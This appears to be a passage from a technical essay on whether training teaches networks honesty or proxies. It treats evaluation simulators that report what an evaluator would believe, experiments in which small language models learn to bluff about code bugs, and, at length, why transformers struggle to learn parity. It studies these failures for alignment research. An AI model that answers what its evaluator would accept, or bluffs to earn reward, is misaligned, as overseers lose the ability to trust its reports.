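The weakness of this argument is that human text also supplies the alternatives to honesty. Flatterers and people-pleasers are as familiar in writing as honest advisers, so a network may learn to imitate them just as easily. The Cosmos Institute itself compares misbehaviour by AI systems to what employees and students do when they have too much work and too little supervision. If that comparison is apt, the habit of hiding shortcuts may come from the same text as the norm against it. A network might also learn the concept of "what people generally call true", which would suit a human simulator. The argument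 gives good reason to think that honesty is easy for a language model to learn, but not that it is easier than every proxy.

Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of a network's behaviour the persona selection model explains. They say something other than the Assistant character might act as an agent. If so, selecting an honest character would not determine how the whole system behaves.

### Simple by which measure?

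A preference for simple rules helps only if the intended rule is simple by the network's measure. No learner does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible target rules, so a bias that helps with some rules must hurt with others. Parity, the rule that checks whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, is simple to state but can be far from simple by the network's measure.

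A program can compute parity in one line, by adding up the bits and taking the remainder after dividing by 2. The same program works for ten bits or a thousand.

Another way to write a rule is as an OR of ANDs, a list of patterns of which at least one must match. For two bits, parity is "the first is 1 AND the second is 0, OR the first is 0 AND the second is 1". Each condition on a single bit is a literal, so this formula has four. The formula gets long quickly as bits are added. A pattern that leaves out any bit would match both an odd string and an even one, so each of the 2^(*n*−1) odd strings of *n* bits needs its own pattern of *n* literals. For ten bits, that is 512 patterns and 5,120 literals.

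A third measure is sensitivity, the number of positions in a string where flipping the bit changes the answer. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so its sensitivity is always *n*. The table compares five rules on strings of ten bits.

| Rule | Literals in the shortest OR of ANDs | Average sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the first bit 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Do the first two bits differ? | 4 | 2 |
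| Are more than half of the bits ones? | 1,260 | 2.5 |
| Are there one or three ones? | 1,300 | 2.5 |
| Is the number of ones odd? | 5,120 | 10 |

A person can state each of these rules in a short sentence. A rule that assigned a random answer to each of the 1,024 strings would take a list of about a thousand answers to describe, yet its average sensitivity would be about 5, half that of parity.

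The proxy "one or three ones" is about a quarter as complex as parity by both measures in the table. A learner that used either measure of simplicity would choose the proxy whenever both rules fit the data, though one that used program length might well choose parity.

Real networks may use something closer to the measures in the table. Mingard's thesis makes this exact for a simplified two-layer network whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit detects one pattern, and the output unit turns on if any pattern matches. Each nonzero first-layer weight stands for one literal, so the smallest set of weights that computes a rule corresponds to its shortest OR of ANDs, and weight decay penalises the length of that formula. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a network with 2^(*n*−1) hidden units can compute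 any rule on *n* bits. In the simplified network, parity uses all of those units.

This makes parity extremely rare among random settings of the weights. There are 65,536 possible functions on strings of four bits, and by the thesis's calculation, a random network of this kind computes parity about twice in 100 billion tries. That makes parity around 700,000 times rarer than the average function. This probability is the same kind of quantity as exact-solution volume. So a rule can have a one-line program and still almost never turn up, without contradicting the earlier ceiling on probability.

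The thesis also tested how well the simplified networks learn rules over strings of seven bits. With weight decay, they learned parity over the first four bits, and in one case found exactly the shortest formula. They failed to learn parity over all seven bits, and more training data lowered their accuracy on new strings.

Mingard explains this result with an example in which the correct rule is the parity of four bits. If the training data consists of the four strings that begin with 00, the simplest rule that fits is the parity of the last two bits, which is right on a third of the remaining strings. Adding the other four strings that begin with 0 changes the simplest rule to the parity of the last three bits, which is wrong on every string that begins with 1. In this example, a learner that prefers simple rules learns a proxy rule, and the additional data lowers its accuracy on new strings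 from 33% to zero.

The simplified network exaggerates how hard parity is. For parity on ten bits, it needs 512 hidden units, each checking for one exact pattern. An ordinary network needs only about ten, because its hidden units can respond to the number of ones. Mingard lists the difference between these discrete networks and ordinary ones as a limitation.

The thesis reviews some evidence from more realistic networks. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers learn rules with low sensitivity more readily than rules like parity. Geirhos and colleagues showed image-recognition networks pictures in which the texture suggested one object and the shape another, and the networks mostly classified them by texture. Texture is simpler for a network that scans small patches of an image, but people mostly name objects by shape. This is probably the closest of these cases to the worry about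 honesty, because the networks were good at their task and had still learned something other than what people meant.

### Changing what counts as simple

Optimists can reply that developers influence which rules are simple for a network. A recurrent network can track parity with one bit of memory. Networks that scan images patch by patch do much better on photographs than networks without this structure, even though both can express the same rules. Weight decay helped Mingard's simplified networks learn parity over four bits. Training data also changes which rules are simple, and pre-training on human text may be the largest such change anyone has made, so a rule that is hard for a small untrained network to learn could be easy for a language model.

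This reply is right but incomplete. The developers of an image classifier can check its answers against trusted labels and keep the architecture that does best. Developers have no such test for honesty on questions that people can't answer, so they could change the bias without knowing whether the change helped.

Pushing networks towards simpler solutions is not a safe default either, since a later section describes sorting networks whose simpler solution generalizes worse. A change helps only if it makes honest answers simpler relative to predicted human answers, and no experiment described so far measures that.

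## The case that ambiguous feedback is the real obstacle

Whether honesty is easy or hard for a network to learn, the feedback has to favor it over the alternatives. If "say what you believe" and "say what people will accept" both get full marks on every training question, the marks don't favor either one. The blog Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that if the training answers contain no mistakes, the AI has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling questioners what they already think is true.

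An impossibility theorem from June 2026 makes the argument precise. It assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so honest answers need no translation between concepts. The problem it identifies would therefore remain even if Christiano's worry about translation were unfounded.

### A weather reporter as a diagram

The theorem uses causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's observations, decisions and rewards depend on each other. For example, an AI system might report each morning whether it is raining in a mountain town. It uses radar data that people can't interpret and a picture from a camera in the town square. A human evaluator looks at the same picture, decides whether it is raining, and rewards the system if its report agrees.

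| Variable | Type | Depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | Chance | Nothing else in the diagram |
| Radar data | Chance | Rain |
| Camera picture | Chance | Rain |
| Evaluator's verdict | Chance | Camera picture |
| Report | Decision | Radar data, camera picture |
| Reward | Utility | Report, evaluator's verdict |

Each chance variable has fixed probabilities given the variables it depends on. The diagram leaves the decision to the agent's policy, which specifies a report for every combination of radar data and picture. The diagram can also represent changes in the world. A wet winter changes the probability of rain, and an iced-over lens that always shows a dry square changes how the picture depends on the rain. Training covers only some of these situations.

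The picture, the verdict and the report are observable to the developers, but the rain is latent, or hidden from them. They can only compute rewards from what they observe, so they cannot simply reward the system for saying "rain" when it is really raining.

A report is truthful if it matches the weather, and honest if it gives the answer the agent considers most likely. If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 60%, and rain and fog 20% each, "sunshine" is the honest answer even if it then rains. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken offside call is likewise honest but not truthful.

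An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. A training strategy consists of a reward based on observable variables, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that trains the agent on that data.

### When correct feedback rewards honesty

The same formal work also shows that if developers reward true answers, an agent does best by giving its honest best guess, even if its guesses are often wrong. Suppose the weather reporter thinks rain is 70% likely. By its own estimate, saying "rain" earns 0.7 on average and saying "dry" earns 0.3. Random marking errors don't change which answer earns more. If the evaluator marks one answer in ten wrongly at random, "rain" still earns 0.66 and "dry" 0.34.

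For very capable agents, honesty and truthfulness coincide. This result builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), which proved that an agent cannot handle a decision task robustly unless it has learned cause and effect in its environment. As the agent gets closer to the best possible reward in every situation, its probabilities get closer to the real ones. If its observations are enough to settle whether it is raining, then at some level of capability it will always give the right answer a probability above one half. Its best guess is then always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

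The proof covers almost all environments that meet two conditions. The best policy has to change when the environment changes, and the agent's decision must affect nothing but its reward. The second condition is restrictive because people usually ask questions so they can act on the answers.

A larger limitation is that these results cover only questions on which the feedback is correct. Economists have designed auctions in which bidders do best by revealing what an item is worth to them, but the auctioneer has to hand over the item and collect the payment every time. Developers want an AI system to stay honest even when nobody can check or reward its answer.

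### The theorem and its proof

The impossibility theorem has three conditions:

1. The training reward is 1 if the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise.
2. The evaluator never makes a mistake in the training situations, but does in at least one situation outside them.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training situations. In other words, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

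Under these conditions, training may produce not an honest agent but an evaluation simulator, which says what the evaluator would believe. This generalizes the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described in 2021, because the evaluator could also be a test suite or another AI system.

We can prove this by comparing two goals for the weather reporter, "match the weather" and "match the verdict". In training the camera always works, so the verdict is always right and the same reports are best for both goals. An agent that pursues "match the verdict" perfectly in every situation therefore earns the full reward throughout training. This makes it robustly capable there, so by the third condition training may produce it. Once the lens ices over and the verdict is wrong, the agent still matches the verdict and reports that the town is dry when it is raining.

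| Camera | Weather | Honest report | Simulator's report | Who matches the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | Rain | Rain | Rain | Both |
| Working | Dry | Dry | Dry | Both |
| Iced over | Rain | Rain | Dry | Simulator only |
| Iced over | Dry | Dry | Dry | Both |

This is the same problem as in the parity example, where the short strings fit both "odd" and "one or three". More training days with a working camera would not help, just as more copies of those strings would not.

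### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem depends most on its third condition, which is that training could produce any agent with a perfect score. The proof shows that the simulator is one such agent. A shorter version of the result is that no feedback based only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. That version omits the third condition, and without it the claim could be false, because a training algorithm might have an inductive bias that always selects the honest agent. Developers who knew this about their algorithm could rule out the simulator, so the theorem would not apply to them.

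The word "may" is also consistent with any probability from one in a billion to near certainty. The same proof would apply to addition. For any network trained on sums of up to ten digits, some rule gives right answers up to ten digits and wrong answers from eleven on, so an indifferent training strategy can't guarantee that the network learns addition either. Yet the small transformer in the previous section learned to add on a clock from 30% of the possible pairs. Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI faced with such a tie will decide for inscrutable reasons or "just flip a coin", but the proof doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally likely.

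Ambiguous feedback is more worrying when teaching honesty than when teaching addition. A rule that adds correctly only up to ten digits is contrived, but predicting what an evaluator will believe is a useful skill that a network may have anyway. Anyone can also test a network on eleven-digit sums, but developers can't easily test its honesty on questions where their own best judgement is wrong.

Watching the agent more closely in familiar situations does not solve this. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even an agent with a known goal can be unpredictable in new situations, because its behaviour does not reveal which model of the world it has learned. In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and two different causal models fit everything that it and its observers have seen. The AI is then used on patients who have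 taken a second drug that improved their blood pressure. Under one model, treatment A scores 0.8 on average and treatment B scores 0.2. Under the other, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.8. Nobody can tell from the earlier data which treatment the AI will choose.

Behaviour can still rule out some choices. In this example, observers could rule out treatment B if two shares added up to more than 1: the share of patients who had improved blood pressure and did well on A, and the share who had it and did badly on B. The shares here are only 0.4 and 0.2, so observers can't rule out B this way. The sum can exceed 1 only if improved blood pressure was already common in the original data, so observers can get this kind of reassurance mainly when the new situation resembles the old one.

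### When the evaluator's mistakes are predictable

A companion theorem covers training in which the evaluator does make mistakes that the agent can predict. Suppose the lens ices over on a few training days when the radar data shows rain, so the agent can tell that the evaluator will wrongly say "dry". An honest report loses the reward on those days, so *every* robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A single predictable mistake is enough, but only because robust capability requires a perfect score. Real training never achieves one, and a very rare mistake might have no noticeable effect.

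In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a case of this kind with small language models. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns a reward *r* if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns *b* without any check. When the function is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *r* only if the counterexample works.

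If the model finds a working counterexample with probability *p*, honesty earns more reward on average when *p* × *r* is greater than *b*. One of the models started with *p* = 0.735, so *r* had to be more than about 1.36 times *b*. This comparison predicted the outcomes fairly well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. They define collapse as honest verdicts on at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. No run collapsed if honesty earned more reward at the start. In six of the seven combinations, runs did collapse when the reward for honesty was low enough.

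Simply increasing the reward for the honest verdict can cause false alarms. When *p* × *r* was three times *b*, both code models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy.

The order of training mattered as well. On the harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a large reward for honesty and then reduced it. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The same model trained with the smaller reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% honest after 160 steps. So the final reward for honesty doesn't determine the result on its own, at least over runs of this length. The theorems don't cover such effects because they apply only to agents that have already reached the maximum reward.

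These experiments are evidence about mistaken feedback, because the feedback favours bluffing when honesty gets too little reward. They don't show what happens when honesty and the proxy get the same reward.

### Rewarding what the network believes

The impossibility theorem applies to training strategies that depend only on behaviour. Developers who could read a network's beliefs could reward it for answers that match them. Information about those beliefs may well be available. In Bottman and Oblomkov's easier logic puzzles, a linear probe fitted before training could still read the truth from a model that had learned to bluff.

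In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train a language model, Gemma 3 12B, to make fewer false claims and to withdraw or correct those it did make. A larger model with web search first labelled claims and corrections as good or bad. The researchers trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations, then rewarded Gemma according to the probes. The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from Gemma making fewer in the first place. The rest came from corrections, including their effect on what the model wrote afterwards.

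The labels can reintroduce the ambiguity. A probe trained on an outside grader's judgements might detect false claims, or it might detect claims the grader would call false. If the grader is always right, the labels fit both possibilities. A later section describes probes with a similar problem. Prasad and colleagues argue that their probes can express only a few rules and reuse concepts the model already has, which leaves less room for unintended solutions. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the probe's inductive bias.

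More flexible ways of reading a network have further risks. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and warns that the reading model can come to miss the information it is supposed to reveal.

### Making more of the world observable

Developers can also improve the evaluator. A second camera in the mountain town would reveal the ice on the first. For code, developers can insert bugs themselves, as Bottman and Oblomkov did, so they know the right answer even if an ordinary reviewer would miss it. Training on such cases penalizes an agent that simulates the ordinary reviewer.

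The proof also applies to the improved evaluator, because an agent could learn to say what someone with two cameras would believe. But this agent is wrong less often than the first simulator. If the evaluator were never wrong, simulating it would do no harm. So developers may not need to eliminate every simulator, as long as the remaining ones are right on the questions that matter.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such a plan. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and each has a reason to point out flaws the judge would otherwise miss. The aim is to keep the share of wrong answers below some limit. Training then continues while the system is in use, so new kinds of questions enter the training data soon after they appear.

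This approach avoids the theorem because it doesn't require certainty, but it makes sense only where a few errors can't do serious damage. Buhl and colleagues choose a research agent in a datacentre with no outside connection, which the developers reset after each task. They do not think their argument is strong enough to rely on yet. Debate has helped judges in experiments where the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not reliably in other settings. Getting good human judgements may be one of the hardest parts, because systematic errors, unlike random ones, don't average out in training, and an agent can learn to predict them.

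Even when the training data contains cases that separate the two rules, those cases may be too rare to affect the average reward much. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent with a nearly optimal average reward can still pursue a proxy goal. This cannot happen if training minimizes worst-case regret, which is the most reward the agent loses in any situation compared with the best possible policy. But minimizing worst-case regret only helps if the training environment includes the separating cases and the reward is correct on them.

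### Simplicity as the tie-breaker

The ambiguity argument is more compatible with the other two than it may seem. Christiano already assumes that honest answers and predicted human answers are the same on the training questions. Optimists accept that other rules fit the data, but say that networks will learn the simple, familiar one. When feedback fits two rules equally well, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns, so the outcome depends on which rule is simpler for the network.

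The formula for idealized Bayesian learners in the first section, *n* × ℓ + λ × log *n*, shows how strong this effect could be. After *n* examples, two rules with the same training error differ only in the second term, where λ is the rule's complexity. The odds in favour of the simpler rule grow roughly as *n* raised to the power of the difference in λ. With a difference of 5, doubling the ambiguous data makes the odds 32 times larger. So for this learner, more ambiguous data strengthens the existing preference, whether it favours honesty or the proxy.

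An honest rule can therefore have a short description and still lose to a shorter one. In the earlier invented example, the honest translator took 1,500 bits and the human simulator 2,000. If the simulator took 1,400 bits instead, ambiguous feedback would do nothing to stop a learner that prefers short descriptions from choosing it. Feedback that separates the two rules could reverse the result at either length, but someone has to know the right answers to questions where the rules disagree.

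*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a system learn the intended rule when the feedback fits another rule equally well. The proposed system would record most text as something a person said, such as "the mayor wrote that it rained", and treat "it rained" as a separate, hidden fact that may explain the statement. Developers would then ask the system about the fact rather than about what someone would say. Bengio and colleagues assume that the system will come to rely on such facts because one fact can explain many statements. For example, rain explains the mayor's remark, a wet-weather warning and a cancelled football match.

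This is a plausible reason for facts to be the simpler explanation, but "people generally believe it rained" could also explain many statements. If nearly all the evidence is what people say, and they share a mistake, the popular belief may explain that evidence better than the truth does. Bengio and colleagues describe their assumption as an empirical premise that still needs testing, and say their design only partly solves the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

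## Why networks fail to learn parity

A network may fail to learn a rule for any of four reasons: the feedback is ambiguous, the network cannot express the rule, solutions are rare, or the gradient carries no signal. Parity is the best-studied case of all four.

### A transformer that counts

Early results suggested that transformers could not compute parity. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proved this for an idealized transformer with hard attention, where each position takes information from one other position. Every such transformer makes mistakes on long enough strings, while recurrent networks can compute parity at any length.

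Real transformers average over many positions, and Chiang and Cholak used this to build their two-layer transformer for parity. It places a start marker at position 0 and the bits after it, then works as follows:

1. The first attention layer averages over the whole string. This gives every position the value *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of ones and *n* is the length including the marker.
2. The small network at each position compares *k*/*n* with the position's own number divided by *n*. It leaves a mark only where the two are equal, which is at position *k*.
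3. In the second layer, one part of the attention gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The sign of the difference shows whether the mark is at an odd position.

For 10110, the mark is at position 3, which is odd, so the answer is yes.

The network always gives the right answer, but with little confidence. When *n* is even, the final score is 2 tanh(*c*)/*n*², with a plus sign for yes and a minus sign for no. The constant *c* sets how strongly the second layer favours odd or even positions. When *c* is 1, the network gives the right answer a probability of 50.4% if *n* is 10, and 50.00004% if *n* is 1,000. Layer normalization, a standard step that rescales the numbers at each position to a fixed spread, can magnify the difference between yes and no and make the network confident at every length. This only works without the small constant that practical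 implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a more realistic construction, with four layers, no layer normalization, and position codes that do not depend on the length of the string. It also works when each position can use information only from earlier ones, as in most language models.

They also proved that no single-layer transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. In one layer, each attention head outputs ratios of weighted sums of the bits, and a network of fixed size can compare these ratios only a limited number of times. The average sensitivity of the rule it computes therefore grows no faster than about √*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors, while parity has an average sensitivity of *n*.

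A transformer with a few layers can therefore express parity, so the transformers in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments clearly didn't fail because they were unable to express it. They had four layers and far more than the eight or so hidden units that parity on eight-bit strings needs, yet they could not fit even strings of that length. Altabaa and colleagues also compared seven theories of what transformers can do. Four correctly predict that parity is hard, but the paper concludes that three of these give the wrong reason, which is that their idealized transformers cannot express it.

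### A solution that small errors destroy

Chiang and Cholak varied the one weight that controls the count in step 1 of their hand-built network to see why training never found their solution. The error rises and falls so rapidly around the weight's correct value of 1 that gradient descent would have trouble finding the solution even from nearby.

The construction explains these swings. If the weight is 1.002 instead of 1, the count comes out 0.2% too high. For a string with 500 ones, the mark then lands on position 501, and the network gives the opposite answer.

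Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that any transformer that computes parity on long strings is brittle, meaning that small random changes to its weights tend to break it. Attention averages over the string, so without layer normalization, flipping one bit in a string of *n* bits changes the output by only about 1/*n*. Flipping any bit also reverses the parity, so the network has to amplify this small change enough to reverse its answer. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalization, which divides the numbers at each position by their spread. Layer normalization amplifies strongly only when the spread is close to zero, and a small random change to the weights usually increases the spread, which sharply reduces the amplification. Longer strings require more amplification, which makes the solution more fragile.

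Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights. If the network outputs 1 for yes and −1 for no, the sharpness of a wide network that computes parity reaches about 1 on long enough strings, however small the change to the weights. Sharpness would also be 1 if the change made the output drop to 0, halfway between yes and no, on every string.

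In transformers trained on one string length at a time, from 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and first-symbol, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the error dropped suddenly and sharpness jumped at the same moment.

So ordinary training can sometimes fit parity at a fixed, moderate length. Hahn and Rofin analysed only the runs that succeeded, so their results do not show how often this happens. Their theorem also describes the error around a solution, not the path that training takes to get there. But it does explain why success at one length helps so little at another. Weights that are slightly off may be good enough for 25 bits and useless for 250. (If the network writes down the running parity after each bit, the sharpness stays low even at around 300 bits. A later section discusses this repair.)

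### How much room the solutions take up

Solutions that tolerate little error also make up a small share of all possible weight settings. Zhu and Chiang prove what makes exact-solution volume shrink in one-layer transformers. This volume is the share of weight settings that solve a task at length *n*.

| Rule | Share of settings that work | What the weights have to get right | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
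| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-symbol | Does not shrink towards zero | Attention concentrates on position 1 | 100% |
| Majority | About 1/(*n* log *n*) | The answer flips once, between two neighbouring counts | 83% |
| Indexing | About 1/*n*³ | Attention peaks at whichever position the input asks for | 60% |
| Parity | Zero once *n* exceeds the number of hidden units plus one | The answer flips at every count | Not trained |

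For majority, the weights only have to place one boundary correctly. But attention provides the share of ones, not their number, and in a string of length *n* the shares on either side of the boundary differ by only 1/*n*, so the boundary has to be more precise on longer strings.

Indexing is harder because one set of weights has to work for every position *k* that the input might ask for. In Zhu and Chiang's model, attention depends on a score for each position. The score at a distance Δ from position *k*, minus the score at *k* itself, is

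Δ × (2χ*k*² + ℓ*k* + φ) + Δ² × (χ*k* + δ),

where χ, ℓ, φ and δ are combinations of the weights. (This ℓ has nothing to do with the average error in the earlier formula for Bayesian learners.) The difference should be negative for every Δ other than zero, so that attention peaks at *k*. This requires the first bracket to stay small. Since the formula multiplies χ by *k*² and ℓ by *k*, and *k* can be as large as *n*, χ has to be within roughly 1/*n*² of zero and ℓ within roughly 1/*n*. Random weights meet both conditions about 1/*n*³ of the time.

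Zhu and Chiang used this calculation to improve the model by limiting the part of the attention score that makes the *k*² term grow. Only the condition on ℓ then gets stricter with length, so the share shrinks only as 1/*n* in the version that reached 85% accuracy. Among 100 networks of the original design trained on indexing, those with smaller errors χ and ℓ, adjusted for training length, also tended to be more accurate on unseen lengths (rank correlations of −0.66 and −0.52).

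Parity fails in this model for a more basic reason. The network's score depends only on the number of ones in the input. Each hidden unit can add one bend to the graph of this score, so *h* units give at most *h* + 1 straight pieces. Each piece can cross zero at most once, so the answer can flip at most *h* + 1 times. Parity on *n* bits needs *n* flips, so no weights can compute it once *n* is larger than *h* + 1. Parity fails here because the network cannot express it, so the failure is not evidence that weights computing parity are scarce when they exist.

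*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* extends the question to deeper transformers. It proves that when a transformer is wide enough for its depth and the input strings are long enough, random weights almost surely produce a function with some strings on which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no such strings, because every flip changes its answer, so random weights almost never compute it. This bias comes from the architecture, since a function that assigned each string's answer by coin toss would have such strings only about 63% of the time.

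But first-symbol has no such strings either, so the theorem cannot explain why transformers learn first-symbol but not parity. Sharpness distinguishes the two rules better, because it rises with length for parity but hardly at all for first-symbol.

### Why training gets so little signal

With three bits, it is easy to see how little any part of the input reveals about parity.

| First two bits | If the third is 0 | If the third is 1 |
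| --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | Even | Odd |
| 01 | Odd | Even |
| 10 | Odd | Even |
| 11 | Even | Odd |

Knowing two bits of a three-bit string doesn't help predict its parity, because the remaining bit can make the number of 1s either even or odd. By contrast, if the first two bits match, they determine the majority whatever the third bit is. For parity, a network that has learned to use only some of the bits does no better than guessing on random strings, whatever their length.

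The same property weakens the gradient. Suppose training minimizes the squared error, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. The gradient for one weight is then the average over all strings *x* of

2 × (output(*x*) − target(*x*)) × *g*(*x*),

where *g*(*x*) is the rate at which the output on *x* changes with that weight. The target affects this only through the average of target(*x*) × *g*(*x*), which measures how strongly the target correlates with *g*.

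There are 2^*n* possible parity rules on *n* bits, one for each subset of bits that could determine the answer. Any two of them agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of a function *g*'s correlations with all 2^*n* rules add up to the average of *g*², so *g* cannot correlate strongly with many of them. The typical correlation is 1/√(2^*n*) of the size of *g*. For 31 bits, that is about 1 in 46,000, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset determines the answer. Detecting a difference this small would take around two billion random examples, about as many as there are strings of 31 bits.

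This argument applies to a typical subset of bits, so one particular parity could still be easy to learn. Shoshani and Shamir ruled this out for networks with one hidden layer, as long as the parity depends on enough bits and the training method adds random noise. Each hidden unit in these networks switches on when a weighted sum of the bits passes a threshold. The proof relies on a new result about how quickly the correlations between such threshold rules and parities fall as the parities depend on more bits.

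Special starting weights can supply the missing signal. If a hidden unit gives all 31 bits the same weight and switches on when more than half are ones, its correlation with the parity of all the bits is about 0.14 in magnitude, thousands of times the typical value. This works because equal weights make the unit respond only to the number of ones. These weights already contain a large part of the rule, and developers would choose them only if they knew that the order of the bits didn't matter.

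The general calculation doesn't explain the failures Altabaa and colleagues found at eight bits, because the typical correlation there is 1/16, which a few thousand examples are more than enough to detect. The likely reason for the failures is that transformers with random weights are less correlated with eight-bit parity than an average function is. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* measured the sensitivity of transformers with random weights and found that it was close to zero for most strings.

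### Finding three bits among fifty

In sparse parity, only a few bits count, and the network has to learn which ones. If three bits out of 50 count, there are 19,600 possible subsets, compared with about 10¹⁵ when any number of bits can count, so the gradient carries much more information about the right one.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that ordinary training can learn parities that depend on only a few of the *n* input bits. Accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then jumps to nearly perfect. The number of steps before the jump grows as a power of *n*, and the exponent is larger when the parity depends on more bits.

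Barak and colleagues showed that the network makes steady progress before its accuracy jumps, rather than finding the solution by luck in a blind search. The gradient is slightly stronger for the bits that determine the parity, and training gradually amplifies this difference while accuracy stays flat. Unlike in grokking, even accuracy on the training data can stay at chance until the jump.

Transformers still learn sparse parity unreliably. Altabaa and colleagues' networks could learn it, but with 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies noisy sparse parity. It suggests that attention helps a transformer find the relevant bits quickly when the signal in the gradient is strong compared with the noise, and that more varied training data would make this harder, but it leaves this hypothesis for future work.

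### Counting up to a limit

A network that fits parity on short strings after training may have learned something other than parity. Chiang and Cholak describe a network from the 1980s that shows how this can happen. For strings of four bits, it has four hidden units. The first switches on when the string contains at least one 1, the second when it contains at least two, and so on. The output adds the first and third units and subtracts the second and fourth.

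| Number of ones | Units that are on | Total | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 0 | No |
| 1 | First | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | First two | 0 | No |
| 3 | First three | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | All four | 0 | No |
| 5 or more | All four | 0 | No |

The network's output is correct for every string of four bits. On longer strings, this simple counting network would have too few units to compute parity, and would instead compute exactly "one or three ones", the proxy rule from the first section. David Rumelhart and colleagues, who designed the network, also showed that training can find a solution of this kind from random weights.

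Transformers have a further problem, which is that attention gives them the proportion of ones in a string rather than the count. Three ones make up 30% of a ten-bit string but 3% of a hundred-bit string, so a rule based on proportions that works at one length can fail at another, even if the count is familiar. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that transformers failed to generalize parity to longer strings even in a version of the task that capped the number of ones in accepted strings.

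Hahn and Rofin tested more directly which rule a transformer learns when several fit the data. They assigned random answers to all 1,024 strings of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. On the remaining strings, the transformers' answers were less sensitive to flipping a single bit than the assigned answers were, and the effect was strongest with the smallest training sets. New transformers trained on these less sensitive answers also reached flatter solutions. So when several rules fit the data, transformers tend towards the less sensitive ones, and no rule is more sensitive than parity.

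This preference can even hurt performance on the training data. In *Sometimes less is more*, transformers coped very well with noisy data because of their strong bias towards simple rules. But the same bias often stopped them from learning complex rules when the data also contained a shortcut.

### A network that learns the rule

Recurrent networks can learn parity from short strings and apply it at any length. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on short strings and found that the networks could still be correct on strings of up to 10,000 bits. They worked out how this happens using a network with 100 hidden units, trained on all strings of up to ten bits.

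During training, van Rossem and Saxe tracked the network's hidden state after each bit. At first, the network developed a separate state for almost every training string, which amounts to memorizing the answers. Many of these states then merged. For example, the strings 1 and 100 can share a state because both contain an odd number of ones, so they have the same correct answer, even after the same bits are added to both.

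States merge because similar states produce similar outputs. If the network already gives the right answer in one state, moving a nearby state closer to it also improves the answer in the nearby state. Once two states have merged, the network treats the strings that led to them identically. In all 103,460 merged pairs that van Rossem and Saxe found, the two strings needed the same answers after any further bits.

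When enough states have merged, every new bit leads from one existing state to another, so the network works as a finite-state machine on strings of any length. The error on strings of every length drops at the same time. The trained network had duplicate states, and removing them left a machine with two states, odd and even.

The architecture also affects which rule is simpler. A state machine that checks for "one or three ones" needs five states, for counts of zero, one, two, three, and four or more. Parity needs only two, so a process that merges states favours parity over this proxy.

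The outcome still depends on the training conditions. States merged only if there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. All the networks fitted their training data, but those on one side of a sharp boundary scored 100% on strings of 100 bits, while those on the other side scored about 50%.

The training data probably helped in another way. It included one-bit strings, where the single bit determines the answer, and the beginning of every longer string as a separate example, so the network could learn the effect of one bit at a time.

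van Rossem and Saxe's theory leaves out many other effects of training, and it fits transformers less well. When they trained a transformer on subtraction with wrap-around, its attention patterns merged but its hidden states showed no clear merging.

### What makes parity hard

A rule that depends on every input bit isn't necessarily hard to learn. Majority and parity both depend on every bit, but in majority each bit alone is weak evidence for the answer. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers learned majority on 256 bits, and some trained on at most 32 bits also worked on 256.

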